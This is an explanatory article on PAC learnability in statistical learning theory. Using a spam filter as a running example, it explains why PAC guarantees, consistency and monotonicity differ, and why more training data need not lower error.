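# PAC learnability and why more training data does not guarantee better performance

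## Training sets, error and learning curves

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical theory of when a computer program can learn a task from examples and how many examples it needs. Leslie Valiant introduced it in 1984, after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had worked out much of the underlying statistics in the 1970s. A set of candidate prediction rules is PAC learnable if some learning algorithm, given enough examples, will very probably return a rule whose error is close to that of the best rule in the set. The same number of examples must be enough whatever source they come from.

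PAC learnability limits how large a program's error can be at a given number of examples. Below that limit, the error can still rise with an additional example, so the definition does not mean, as many people think, that more training data makes a program better. A few definitions, all illustrated by one small task, explain how this can happen.

### Examples, rules and error

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a standard textbook, begins with a simple spam filter that stores every message a user has marked as spam and bins a new message only if it matches a stored one exactly. This filter catches copies of old spam but misses new spam. A useful filter has to generalise, for instance by picking out words that appear mostly in spam and checking new mail for them.

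An example is a pair (x, y), where x describes a message, say by how often each of a few thousand words occurs in it, and y is its label, spam or not spam. A training set S is a list of n examples. The theory assumes that the examples come from an unknown probability distribution D, which fixes how likely each kind of message is and how likely a message of that kind is to be spam. The same x can occur with both labels, because one user may bin a newsletter that another reads. The learning algorithm has access to D only through the training set.

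The usual further assumption is that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn independently from the same distribution D. This is a simplification for e-mail, because spam arrives in campaigns, so one message makes a near-copy more likely, and spammers change their wording when filters start to catch their messages.

A prediction rule h is a function that takes x and returns a label. A learner A is an algorithm that takes a training set S and returns a rule, A(S). Before any data arrive, the designer chooses the set of rules the learner may return, called the hypothesis class H. In one natural class for spam, each rule gives every word a numerical weight and marks a message as spam if the weights of its words add up to more than a threshold. Each choice of weights and threshold is one rule in H. With a smaller class, the designer makes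 stronger assumptions about what spam looks like and leaves less to be learned from the data.

To compare rules one needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is, called the loss. For sorting tasks it's usually the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. For predicting a number, such as a temperature, a common choice is the square of the difference between the prediction and the truth. The risk of a rule, or its true error, is its expected loss on a new example from D:

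R(h) = E[ℓ(h, (x, y))], with (x, y) drawn from D.

With the zero-one loss, the risk is the probability that the rule mislabels the next message. Nobody can compute it because D is unknown, but the learner can compute the empirical risk, or training error, which is the average loss over the n training examples. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) returns a rule in H with the lowest training error.

ERM can fail badly if H is too large. Suppose that half of all mail is spam and that no message ever arrives twice. If H includes the rule that flags exactly the spam messages in the training set and passes everything else, ERM may return that rule, because its training error is zero. The rule passes all new mail, so it is wrong half the time. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the same construction to introduce overfitting, which is a good fit to the training examples but not to new ones. The gap between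 training error and true error measures the overfitting.

If a rule is fixed before the data are collected, its training error, averaged over all possible training sets, equals its risk. But ERM picks a rule because that rule did well on these particular examples, so its training error tends to underestimate its risk. Fresh examples remove this bias. With probability at least 1−δ, the error on m new examples is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) of the risk, however the learner chose its rule. For 10,000 new messages and δ = 0.05, that is about 1.4 percentage points.

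Part of a filter's risk does not depend on the amount of training data. If the best word-weight filter in H mislabels 2% of mail and the trained filter mislabels 5%, only the three-point difference comes from having a limited sample. More examples from D can shrink that difference, but only a different class of rules could reduce the 2%. If users disagree about whether newsletters are spam, no rule can reduce the risk to zero.

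### The learning curve

The risk of a trained filter depends on which messages happened to be in the training set. Suppose three messages in ten are spam and the learner gets ten messages. About 3% of the time the ten will contain no spam at all, and ERM may then return the rule that nothing is spam. Theorists therefore average over all the training sets of size n that D could have produced:

r(n) = E[R(A(S))], with S an i.i.d. sample of n examples from D.

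The learning curve is the plot of r(n) against n. It depends on both the learner and the distribution, so the same learner can have a very different curve on another user's mail.

Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, distinguish this expected curve from the individual curve, which uses a single training set at each size. An individual curve can jump upward just because the latest batch of messages was unrepresentative. The expected curve averages over training sets, which removes this chance variation, so if r(n+1) is larger than r(n), the extra example makes the learner worse on average.

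In practice researchers can only estimate the curve. For *LCDB 1.1*, a database of measured learning curves, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) divide each dataset at random, using five outer and five inner splits. They train on subsets that start at 16 examples and grow by about 9% a step, measure the error on examples outside the training set, and average the results. These estimates are noisy, so a small bump in a published curve may not be a bump in r(n).

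"Learning curve" has another common meaning. People who train neural networks often use it for a plot of error against training time, measured in passes over the same data. Viering and Loog call that a training curve. It is closer to the original idea, because Hermann Ebbinghaus, who started the study of such curves in 1885, counted how many repetitions a person needs to memorise a string of meaningless syllables. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, call plots against training time iteration curves and plots against sample size observation curves. An iteration curve shows how much a learner gets out of a fixed set of examples. If a spam filter's error starts rising after the twentieth pass over 5,000 messages, that may be a reason to stop earlier, but it is not evidence about how another 5,000 messages would change the error.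 From here on, "learning curve" always means expected risk against sample size.

### Three claims behind "more data helps"

A mail provider deciding whether to pay for 10,000 more labelled messages will hear that more data helps, which can mean three different things.

A PAC guarantee is a proved upper limit on the error that falls as the sample grows. Typically, the limit on the excess error, meaning the error above that of the best rule in the hypothesis class H, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so four times the data halves it. The limit holds for every distribution, so it must be high enough for the worst one. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, describe it as the upper envelope of the learning curves over all distributions. The worst distribution can differ at each sample size, so the envelope need not be the learning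 curve of any real task. The paper illustrates this with a family of curves that each fall exponentially while the envelope over them falls no faster than 1/n. To observe the envelope, an experimenter would have to measure curves for many data sources and keep only the worst error at each size, which nobody does in practice. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) draws the same distinction between the envelope and individual curves for the problem of maximising a seller's revenue.

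Another claim is that the error tends to the best achievable value in the end. This is convergence, and a learner that has it for every distribution is universally consistent. "Best achievable" can mean the best rule in H or the best rule of any kind, depending on the theorem. Convergence doesn't guarantee any particular speed. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David discuss *Memorize*, a slightly more careful version of the filter that stores old messages. It returns the majority label among stored copies of a message and a default label for anything new. It is consistent whenever the possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite strings of characters can. Given enough mail, it will eventually have stored nearly every message that is at all likely under D, but no mail provider could wait that long. Other learners have the same problem. If the learner has to cope with every possible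 rule over an infinite set of inputs, then for any learner, and any rate of improvement however slow, there is a distribution on which the error keeps exceeding that rate as the training set grows. So the provider can't work out from convergence alone how many messages will get the error under 5%.

The remaining claim, monotonicity, is that adding an example never raises the expected error, so r(n+1) ≤ r(n) for every n. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, formally defined it and a weaker form, in which the error may rise at small sample sizes but not from some size N onward. Both forms must hold for every distribution on the given set of examples. Monotonicity is probably what most people have in mind when they say that more data helps, and it is the only one of the three claims that directly concerns the effect of the next example.

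A PAC bound can fall as training data grows while the actual error rises. Suppose the bound on a filter's excess error, meaning its error above that of the best rule in H, drops from 20 percentage points at 1,000 messages to 10 at 4,000, while the actual excess rises from 2 points to 3. The bound holds at both sizes, but the filter got worse. Loog and colleagues make the same point about their own results, which include standard ERM learners whose expected error rises at some sample sizes. They note that PAC guarantees are "merely bounds", which do not determine the shape of the learning curve. If the bound falls all the way to zero, the filter's error must converge to that of the best rule in H, but it can still rise along the way.

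Convergence guarantees no particular speed, as *Memorize* shows, so it doesn't provide a bound that holds for every distribution. It also doesn't rule out increases in error. *Monotone Learning* (Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues, 2022) points out that a learner's error can approach the best possible value and still go up between n and n+1 infinitely often. For such a learner there is always some sequence of growing sample sizes along which the error never increases. But the sequence depends on the distribution, so the provider, who doesn't know D, can't use it to decide how many messages to buy. Even doubling the sample could, in principle, increase the error.

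Monotonicity does not guarantee learning. A filter that ignores its training set and passes every message is monotone, because its learning curve is flat. Loog and colleagues note that *Memorize*, a less trivial example, is monotone for every distribution under the zero-one loss but has no PAC guarantee, because the class of rules it can produce is too rich.

Researchers do confuse these claims. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) lists researchers who assumed that error falls as training data grows, and reports that a reviewer of the 2019 paper called this belief folk wisdom. The list includes Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. In their advice on diagnosing a failed learner, they write that if H contains a perfect rule, the validation error "must start decreasing" once the sample is larger than the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible H is. In that case,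 the theory guarantees a low error once the sample is large enough, but it doesn't determine when the error starts to fall or rule out a later rise.

*Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework* (2025) goes further and calls PAC-learnable problems "theoretically monotone". It derives conservative upper bounds on the error for finite classes and for classes of finite VC dimension, and shows that these bounds fall as the sample grows. The error itself can still rise while staying below a falling bound. The paper also reports experiments on two simple problems in which the measured error fell consistently, but two examples can't establish a claim about every distribution, and Loog and colleagues had already shown that a problem can be PAC learnable without being monotone.

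## What PAC learnability guarantees

A PAC guarantee lets a designer calculate, before collecting any data, how many examples will be enough. The definition has two versions, which make different assumptions about the hypothesis class H.

### The two definitions

The realisable version assumes that some rule in H makes no errors on D. H is PAC learnable in this sense if there are a learner A and a function n(ε, δ) with the following property. For every ε and δ between 0 and 1, and every distribution D on which some rule in H has zero risk, a training set S of at least n(ε, δ) i.i.d. examples from D gives

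R(A(S)) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

The designer chooses ε, the largest error they will tolerate, and δ, the largest probability they will tolerate of drawing a training set that leads the learner to exceed that error. The sample complexity of H is the smallest function n(ε, δ) that satisfies the definition of PAC learnability.

The agnostic version, which David Haussler formalised in 1992, drops the assumption of a perfect rule. D can be any distribution, including one in which identical messages have different labels, and the learner only has to come close to the best rule in H:

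R(A(S)) ≤ min R(h) + ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where the minimum runs over all h in H.

If the best word-weight filter mislabels 2% of mail, an agnostic guarantee with ε = 0.05 allows an error of up to 7%. If the hypothesis class H contains a perfect rule, the lowest error in H is zero, so the agnostic requirement is the same as the realizable one.

The designer picks ε, δ and H, which together fix the number of examples. That number must be enough for every distribution D, including the worst one for the learner. If the number could depend on the distribution, the definition would be much weaker, and even the message-storing filter *Memorize* would meet it. Sutherland (2025) points out an advantage of this order in the lecture notes *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*. The designer controls H and can count the examples, so the guarantee applies without any knowledge of D. The disadvantage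 is that an easy problem may need far fewer examples than the guarantee requires.

Neither ε nor δ can be zero. Any sample may be unrepresentative, like the ten messages with no spam among them, so δ has to be positive. Even a good sample can miss rare cases, so ε has to allow for mistakes on them. A type of message that makes up one in 10,000, for example, has only about a 3% chance of appearing among 300 examples.

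The guarantee also bounds the learning curve. The error exceeds ε with probability at most δ, and it can never exceed 1, so the expected error r(n) is at most ε + δ. If both are 0.05, the curve stays below 10% at every sample size from n(ε, δ) onward.

### Three sources of the theory

The definition combines work from statistics and computer science. The statistical part begins with Bernoulli's theorem that the frequency of an event approaches its probability as the number of independent trials grows. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) asked when this holds for a whole class of events at once, so that even the largest gap between frequency and probability shrinks to zero. They found a sufficient condition that depends on the class but not on the distribution. They had drafted these results in 1966 and announced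 them in 1968. The results apply to learning when the event is "rule h mislabels the example". The event's frequency in the sample is the training error of h, and its probability is the risk. Uniform convergence then means that, with enough examples, training error is close to risk for every rule in H at once.

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked which concepts a machine can learn in a feasible number of steps without being explicitly programmed. Like the modern definition, his required the learning guarantee to hold for every distribution, but it differed in other ways. The random examples were all positive, and for some classes the learner could also ask an oracle whether a particular input was positive. The learned program could miss positive cases but could never accept a negative one. A single parameter controlled both accuracy and confidence.

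In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues first set running time aside and proved that a class is learnable for every distribution exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

### The proof for a finite class

A short argument shows that any finite H is learnable. Suppose H contains a perfect rule and the learner uses ERM. The perfect rule has zero training error, so ERM always returns a rule with zero training error. The learner fails only if the returned rule has risk above ε.

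Any particular bad rule, meaning one with error above ε, labels a random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so it labels all n of them correctly with probability less than (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). For ε = 0.05 and n = 280, that probability is less than one in a million.

But ERM picks its rule after the data arrive and might pick whichever bad rule got lucky. The union bound deals with this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all n examples is at most |H|e^(−εn). If none does, ERM cannot return a bad rule. Requiring |H|e^(−εn) ≤ δ and solving for n gives

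n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

D does not appear in the result.

Suppose a filter uses ten yes/no questions about a message, such as whether it contains a link or whether the sender is in the address book. Each rule is a conjunction that requires a yes to a question, requires a no, or ignores the question, and it flags a message that meets all its requirements. There are 3^10 = 59,049 such rules, plus one that flags nothing. The logarithm of 59,050 is about 11.0, and for δ = 0.05 the logarithm of 1/δ is about 3.0. Dividing their sum by ε = 0.05 gives 280 examples.

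Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra examples than increasing accuracy. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the number of examples required from 280 to 358, while halving ε doubles it. The number required also grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class. With 20 questions instead of ten, 500 examples are enough, although the number of possible answer sheets rises from 1,024 to more than a million. The learner can label sheets it has never received because a conjunction can label them in relatively few ways.

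Being finite is a weak condition, though. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* gives as an example the class of all predictors that a C++ program of at most 10^9 bits can implement. The class is finite, so it is PAC learnable, but for ε = δ = 0.05 the formula gives a sample size of about 14 billion.

### When no rule is perfect

In the agnostic case one mistake no longer rules out a candidate, because the best rule makes mistakes too. The learner has to compare error rates. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average can stray from its expected value. For one fixed rule, the training error differs from the risk by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−nε²/2). By the union bound, the probability that this happens for any rule in H is at most 2|H|e^(−nε²/2), which is no more than δ once

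n ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ).

Suppose that every rule in H has a training error within ε/2 of its risk. The ERM rule's risk is then at most its training error plus ε/2. Its training error is no higher than the best rule's, which is at most the best rule's risk plus ε/2. So the ERM rule's risk is within ε of the best rule's.

For the ten-question filter this comes to about 11,700 examples, 42 times as many as before, and nearly all of the increase comes from replacing 1/ε = 20 with 2/ε² = 800. When H contains a perfect rule, one mistake is enough to eliminate a rule, and a rule that is wrong 5% of the time makes its first mistake after about 20 messages on average. Without a perfect rule, the learner may have to tell a rule that is wrong 30% of the time from one that is wrong 35% of the time. That requires measuring both rates accurately, and the random scatter in a measured rate shrinks only as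 1/√n. With 280 examples, the agnostic bound allows an error up to 32 percentage points above the best rule's.

In the agnostic setting, the labels may be noisy and H may lack the right rule. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) isolates the second problem by studying noise-free labels given by a fixed function of the input that need not be in H. The number of examples needed depends on the diameter K of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its rules disagree. If K is finite, the number grows roughly as 1/ε again, with a multiplier that grows as the cube root of K. The paper's learner achieves this by memorising the labels in the training set, which is safe without noise, and using ERM for all other inputs. If K is infinite, the number can still grow as 1/ε² even without noise, as earlier work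 by Ben-David and Urner had shown.

### VC dimension

The bound with ln|H| is useless for the word-weight filters because they form an infinite class. But any n messages have at most 2^n possible labellings, so even infinitely many rules can label a given sample in only finitely many ways. The VC dimension measures how many of these labellings H can produce. H shatters a set of points if its rules can produce every possible labelling of those points. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinite if H shatters sets of every size.

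A threshold rule assigns label 1 to a number x, such as the length of a message, if x is below some threshold, and 0 otherwise. Threshold rules can give a single point either label, but they can't give 0 to the smaller of two points and 1 to the larger, so their VC dimension d is 1. An interval rule assigns 1 inside some interval and 0 outside. Interval rules shatter any two distinct points, but no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one, so d = 2. For rules that combine up to s intervals, d = 2s, and for rules that combine any finite number of intervals, d is infinite.

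An infinite class can therefore be easy to learn. Thresholds need at most ln(2/δ)/ε examples in the realisable case, which is 74 for ε = δ = 0.05. The learner's error exceeds ε only if no training example falls in the interval of probability ε just below the true threshold, or none falls in the one just above it. With 74 examples, the probability that either happens is at most 0.05.

For a filter with a weight for each of k words and a threshold, d is k + 1, the same as the number of adjustable parameters. The two numbers often match, but not always. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives a class with one parameter θ, built by rounding a sine wave of frequency θ up to 0 or 1, whose VC dimension is infinite.

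Vapnik and Chervonenkis had already found why a finite d is enough. They proved that the number of different labellings a class can produce on n points is either 2^n for every n or bounded by a fixed power of n. Thresholds, for instance, produce only 101 of the roughly 10^30 possible labellings of 100 points. The proof compares the training error with the error on an imaginary second sample of the same size, which stands in for the risk. Only the labellings of the 2n points in the two samples then matter, so a union bound over them works as it did for a finite class. The number of labellings grows like a power of n, while the probability that a given labelling has very different error rates in the two samples falls exponentially, so the union bound tends to zero as n grows. If d is infinite, no sample size is enough for every distribution, by the no-free-lunch theorem.

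A class of infinite VC dimension can still be learned in practice in some cases. Blumer and colleagues describe an algorithm that learns a union of intervals from a small sample if the true union has only a few intervals. The number of examples needed depends on the number of intervals in the true union, so no sample size fixed in advance is enough for the whole class.

### The fundamental theorem and the optimal rates

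For two labels and the zero-one loss, these results combine into what *Understanding Machine Learning* calls the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. The following are equivalent:

- H has finite VC dimension.
- H has the uniform convergence property.
- H is PAC learnable in the realisable sense.
- H is PAC learnable in the agnostic sense.
- Every ERM rule is a successful learner for H, in either sense.

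Surprisingly, the third item implies the fourth, so a class that is learnable when it contains a perfect rule is also learnable when it doesn't, though from more examples. Sutherland notes that since the theorem settles which classes are learnable, recent research has moved on to how fast the error falls.

The VC dimension also largely determines the number of examples. Up to constant factors, the requirements are:

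| Setting | Best possible learner | Any ERM rule |
|---|---|---|
| Realisable | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε | (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε |
| Agnostic | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² |

ERM is optimal in the agnostic case. In the realisable case, some ERM rules need the extra factor ln(1/ε), and for decades no one knew whether a different learner could always avoid it. Steve Hanneke showed that one can in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015), using a majority vote among many rules, each fitted to a different part of the sample. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved that three rules are enough. The learner splits the sample into three equal blocks, finds a rule in H that fits each block perfectly, and takes the majority label. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the rules are wrong. Since the blocks are independent, two rules rarely make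 the same mistakes, and the overlap is small enough to remove the logarithm. The majority vote may not belong to H, but the definition allows this, with H serving only as the standard of comparison.

"Optimal" here refers to the rate and ignores constant factors. Suppose a word-weight filter uses 5,000 words, so that d = 5,001, and some such filter is perfect. The provider wants at most 5% error with 99% confidence. The lower bound in Sutherland's notes implies that no learner that returns a word-weight filter can guarantee this with 3,125 messages or fewer. The upper bound of Blumer and colleagues implies that about 6.4 million are enough for any ERM rule. The proved bound for the three-way vote has a constant of 10^7, which gives about a trillion messages. It would be smaller than the Blumer bound only at extremely small values of ε. A better proof could shrink the constant, but for now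 the bound is too large to be useful to the provider.

The equivalence fails when the number of labels is unlimited. Suppose each rule has a finite list of e-mail addresses. It labels every address on the list with the complete list, and every other address "none". One example with a list for a label reveals the whole rule. If all the examples say "none", the learner can guess that the list is empty. This guess has error above ε only if the sample missed a list whose addresses have total probability above ε, so 60 examples are enough for ε = δ = 0.05, however long the lists can be. But uniform convergence fails. Suppose the true list is empty and n training examples are drawn uniformly from 100n addresses. An ERM learner may return the rule whose list contains all of those addresses except the ones in the training set, because that rule has zero training error, yet it is wrong on at least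 99% of new examples.

Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, note that for general classes with many labels, where the ERM guarantee no longer applies, the only known algorithm whose error vanishes is the one-inclusion graph. It combines the new point with the training sample and predicts the new point's label by considering how accurately each point's label would be predicted if that point were left out.

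### What the guarantee depends on

The proof for finite classes uses each of its conditions at a particular step, so we can see what happens when one fails.

The guarantee requires training examples and future cases to come from the same distribution D, because the risk is an average over D. Suppose a filter has a risk of 5% on last year's mail, and this year 20% of the mail is of a new kind while the rest is as before. The filter could be wrong on all the new mail, which would raise its error to 24%. Training on more of last year's mail would lower this worst-case error by at most four percentage points.

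The proof multiplies probabilities to obtain (1 − ε)^n, which requires the draws to be independent. If spam arrives in campaigns of ten identical copies, 280 messages amount to only 28 independent draws. With n = 28, the limit |H|e^(−εn) for the ten-question filter exceeds 14,000, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Dependence among training examples can hurt a learner even when every label is correct. In the model of Larsen and colleagues, an adversary looks at n independent examples and adds more, all correctly labeled. ERM keeps its usual guarantee however many examples the adversary adds, because the true rule still fits everything, and any rule that fits the larger set also fits the n original examples. But a constant number of added examples is enough to make two optimal learners, Hanneke's vote and the three-way vote, lose their advantage over ERM. The one-inclusion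 graph can end up with an expected error of 1/4 on a class of VC dimension 1, where its error would otherwise shrink in proportion to 1/n. If the adversary must choose the additions without looking at the sample, the one-inclusion graph recovers its optimal rate.

The designer must also fix the class before looking at the data, because the union bound has to count every rule the learner might have returned. Suppose the designer reads the training messages, picks the ten most informative of 1,000 words and then runs ERM on conjunctions of those ten. Counting only the 59,050 rules on those words would be wrong, because different messages could have led to different words. The class must include conjunctions over every possible choice of ten words, which raises the number of examples the formula requires from 280 to about 1,360.

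Finally, the learner has to find a rule with the lowest training error. If it stops at a rule whose training error is three percentage points above the minimum, the agnostic argument still holds, but the limit on the excess error rises by three points. For many classes, no one knows how to find the minimum in a reasonable time, and this difficulty is separate from having too few examples.

### Learnable from few examples but hard to compute

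Valiant's definition required the learner to run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of variables, the size of the program to be learned and the parameter that sets accuracy and confidence. Many later authors leave this requirement out of PAC learnability and call a class efficiently PAC learnable if it also meets the requirement.

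Conjunctions are efficiently learnable. The learner starts with a conjunction that requires both a yes and a no to every question, so it flags nothing. For each spam message in the training set, the learner deletes the requirements that the message violates. The remaining conjunction always includes every requirement of the true rule, so the filter never flags legitimate mail. With ten questions and 280 messages, this takes a few thousand steps. Word-weight filters are also efficiently learnable in the realisable case, because finding weights that separate spam from other mail is a linear programming problem, which Karmarkar's algorithm solves in polynomial time. Blumer and colleagues note that the perceptron, an older method for the same task, sometimes takes exponential time.

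Other classes need few examples but, as far as anyone knows, an infeasible amount of computation. Valiant cited cryptography as evidence. Suppose a cipher has a 128-bit key, and H contains one rule for each key, which gives the first bit of the encrypted message. H has 2^128 rules, so ERM needs only about 1,835 messages, each paired with its encrypted bit, to reach 5% error with 95% confidence. But an efficient learner would be able to predict the cipher's output without knowing the key, which a good cipher prevents. Trying all the keys would take about 3 × 10^38 attempts.

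Parity functions are easy to learn from correct labels but seem computationally hard to learn when even a small fraction of the labels are wrong. A parity rule selects some of the input bits and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Without noise, each example gives a linear equation whose unknowns indicate which bits are selected, and Gaussian elimination solves the system quickly. Suppose instead that the inputs are 100 random bits and 10% of the labels are wrong. The true rule then has an error of 10%, and every other parity rule has an error of 50%. By the agnostic bound, about 920 examples are enough for ERM to identify the true rule with 95% confidence. But there are 2^100 candidates, too many to check one by one, and Gaussian elimination fails because adding equations together accumulates their errors. Cryptographers conjecture that the noisy problem is hard and build encryption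 schemes on that assumption.

Neural networks raise the same difficulty, since large enough networks can compute anything a circuit of a given size can. Sutherland discusses a theorem by van Rooij and colleagues (2024) about such classes. Suppose some polynomial-time learner could, with non-negligible probability, do slightly better than random guessing on every distribution for which the class contains a perfect rule. Then randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that human-level AI is not achievable in the coming decades.

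Sutherland rejects that conclusion because the theorem is about the worst distribution. If the assumption about NP holds, every fast learner fails on some distributions, but it may do well on others. For instance, a distribution in which the right response is always "banana please" is trivial to learn. The theorem does not establish whether human behaviour, or any other particular task, is among the hard cases.

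## Why no learner can succeed on every problem

A class of infinite VC dimension, whose rules can label arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way, is not PAC learnable. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, which applies to every possible learning algorithm.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

For any learner and any sample size m that is at most half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution D on which some rule makes no errors, but the learner, after m training examples, has an error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. A different learner that always returned that rule would make no mistakes on the same problem.

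The proof in Sutherland's notes uses random labels to show that the distribution D exists. It takes 2m equally likely inputs and labels each one by a coin flip. The learner sees at most m of them in training, so the next input is new to it with probability at least 1/2. A new input's label is independent of the training set, so any prediction for it is wrong with probability 1/2. Averaged over all possible labellings, the learner's expected error is therefore at least 1/4. Some labelling must have an expected error at least as high as the average, and that labelling gives D.

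If the expected error is high, a high error is also fairly likely. Let p be the probability that the error exceeds 1/8. The error is never more than 1, so the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8. Since the expected error is at least 1/4, p must be at least 1/7.

How much the ten-question spam filter can learn from a sample depends on the class of rules that could be true. There are 1,024 possible sets of answers. If the true rule is a conjunction, 280 messages are enough to learn it with at most 5% error at 95% confidence, because they rule out most ways of labelling the unseen sets. Now suppose that any labelling of the 1,024 sets could be the true one, and that all the sets are equally common in the mail. A sample of 280 messages leaves about 76% of the sets unseen and gives no information about their labels, since for each rule that fits the sample and flags an unseen set, another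 rule fits equally well and passes it. Averaged over the labellings, any learner therefore gets half of the unseen sets wrong, so its average error is at least 38%.

The proof requires only that H shatters the 2m inputs, meaning that it can produce every labelling of them. A class of infinite VC dimension shatters sets of every size, so the proof works for every m. For any sample size, some distribution gives the learner an error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, so no sample size meets the PAC requirement for ε = 1/8 and δ = 0.1.

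The hard distribution changes with m, though. In the ten-question example, 10,000 messages would leave only about 0.006% of the mail unseen, so a filter that stored every label would be almost perfect. To make a learner fail with 10,000 examples, the distribution has to cover more inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a learner keeps failing on one fixed distribution however large m gets.

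### Success in the limit, with no deadline

Some learners succeed on every distribution given enough data. The nearest-neighbour rule stores the training set and labels a new message by a majority vote among the k stored messages most similar to it. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that if k grows with the sample size n, but more slowly than n, the expected error tends to the lowest error any rule could achieve. This holds for every D, as long as a fixed number of measurements describes each message.

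With k = √n, for example, 100 messages vote when the filter has stored 10,000, and 1,000 vote when it has stored a million. Having more voters averages out noise in the labels. The voters also make up a smaller share of the stored messages, falling from 1% to 0.1%, so they become more similar to the new message. By Stone's result, the rule is universally consistent. Its error can still rise at some sample sizes, but Pestov (2022) constructed a consistent rule whose expected error never rises, in *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error*.

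Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, proved that no learner can guarantee a rate at which its error approaches the lowest possible error on every distribution. For any learner and any sequence of positive numbers that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a single distribution on which the learner's error exceeds the lowest possible error by more than the nth number in the sequence, for infinitely many sample sizes n.

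A distribution with many rare inputs shows how this can happen. Suppose that half of all mail comes from a first group of senders, a quarter from a second group, an eighth from a third, and so on. Senders within a group are equally active, and a coin flip permanently decides whether each one is a spammer. The fourth group sends one message in 16. If it has 125 billion members, then even after a trillion messages the learner has heard from only about 39% of them. It can only guess about the others, so this group alone adds about 1.9 percentage points to the error on average. The fifth group can be even larger and keep the error above 0.8% for longer. By choosing the group sizes, the designer of the distribution can make the error fall as slowly as they like. The error still tends to zero for *Memorize*, the filter that stores old messages, because any given sender eventually writes.

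In Devroye's theorem, the same distribution is bad at infinitely many sample sizes, whereas in worst-case bounds such as the no-free-lunch theorem, the bad distribution changes with the sample size (Devroye and Lugosi, 1995).

Stone's and Devroye's theorems are compatible because consistency lets the number of examples depend on D. For every D and every ε, there is a finite number of examples, N(D, ε), after which the expected error stays within ε of the lowest possible. PAC learning requires one number N(ε, δ) that works for every D. Each N(D, ε) is finite, but there is no largest one across all distributions, just as there is no largest whole number.

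A mail provider that uses a consistent learner can measure the learner's current error on fresh messages. But even if the error has stayed flat for a million messages, the provider can't conclude that it has reached its minimum, because the learner may have seen only some of a large group of rare senders.

### How fast the error falls when the data source is fixed

A PAC bound may be too pessimistic for a provider whose mail always comes from the same source. Bousquet and colleagues therefore asked how fast the error can fall when D is fixed first. In their definition, a class H is universally learnable at rate R if some learner satisfies

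r(n) ≤ C · R(cn) for all n

on every realisable D, where r(n) is the expected error after n examples. The positive constants C and c may depend on D. In the PAC model they must be the same for every D.

"A Theory of Universal Learning" proves that, for a class with at least three rules, the best learner's error can fall at only three rates as the number of training examples n grows: exponentially, in proportion to 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly. No such class has a best rate of 1/n², for instance.

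Threshold rules on the whole numbers show how a universal rate can differ from a PAC rate. Suppose a filter flags every message shorter than some number of characters. The true threshold is 500, and 1% of messages have 499 characters and 1% have 500. Once the training set contains a message of each of these two lengths, every threshold that fits the sample labels all mail correctly. With n training messages, the probability that either length is missing is at most 2 × 0.99^n, which is about 0.009% at n = 1,000 and shrinks exponentially as n grows.

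The PAC rate for the same class is only 1/n, because the worst distribution can change with n. At n = 1,000, a distribution that gives the critical length probability 1/1,000 is hard for the learner. The sample misses that length about 37% of the time, and a wrong guess then gives an error of 0.1%. By n = 10,000 the learner has almost certainly seen that length, but a sample of that size is just as likely to miss a critical length with probability 1/10,000.

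A class can also be learnable under one of the two theories but not the other. Suppose that all spam comes from a single mail domain, that domain number k has k addresses, and that H contains every rule that flags some set of addresses within one domain. H shatters the addresses of every domain, so its VC dimension is infinite and it is not PAC learnable. But if a filter flags each address once it has sent spam, its error falls exponentially on every fixed D, because only finitely many addresses send spam. If a coin flip decides whether each address in a domain is a spammer, and all the addresses are equally active, the filter's average error after 10,000 messages is about 0.002% for a domain of 1,000 addresses and 49.5% for a domain of a million.

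| Class | VC dimension | PAC rate | Universal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on whole numbers | 1 | 1/n | exponential |
| Thresholds on real numbers | 1 | 1/n | 1/n |
| Spam addresses in one domain | infinite | not learnable | exponential |
| All rules on whole numbers | infinite | not learnable | arbitrarily slow |

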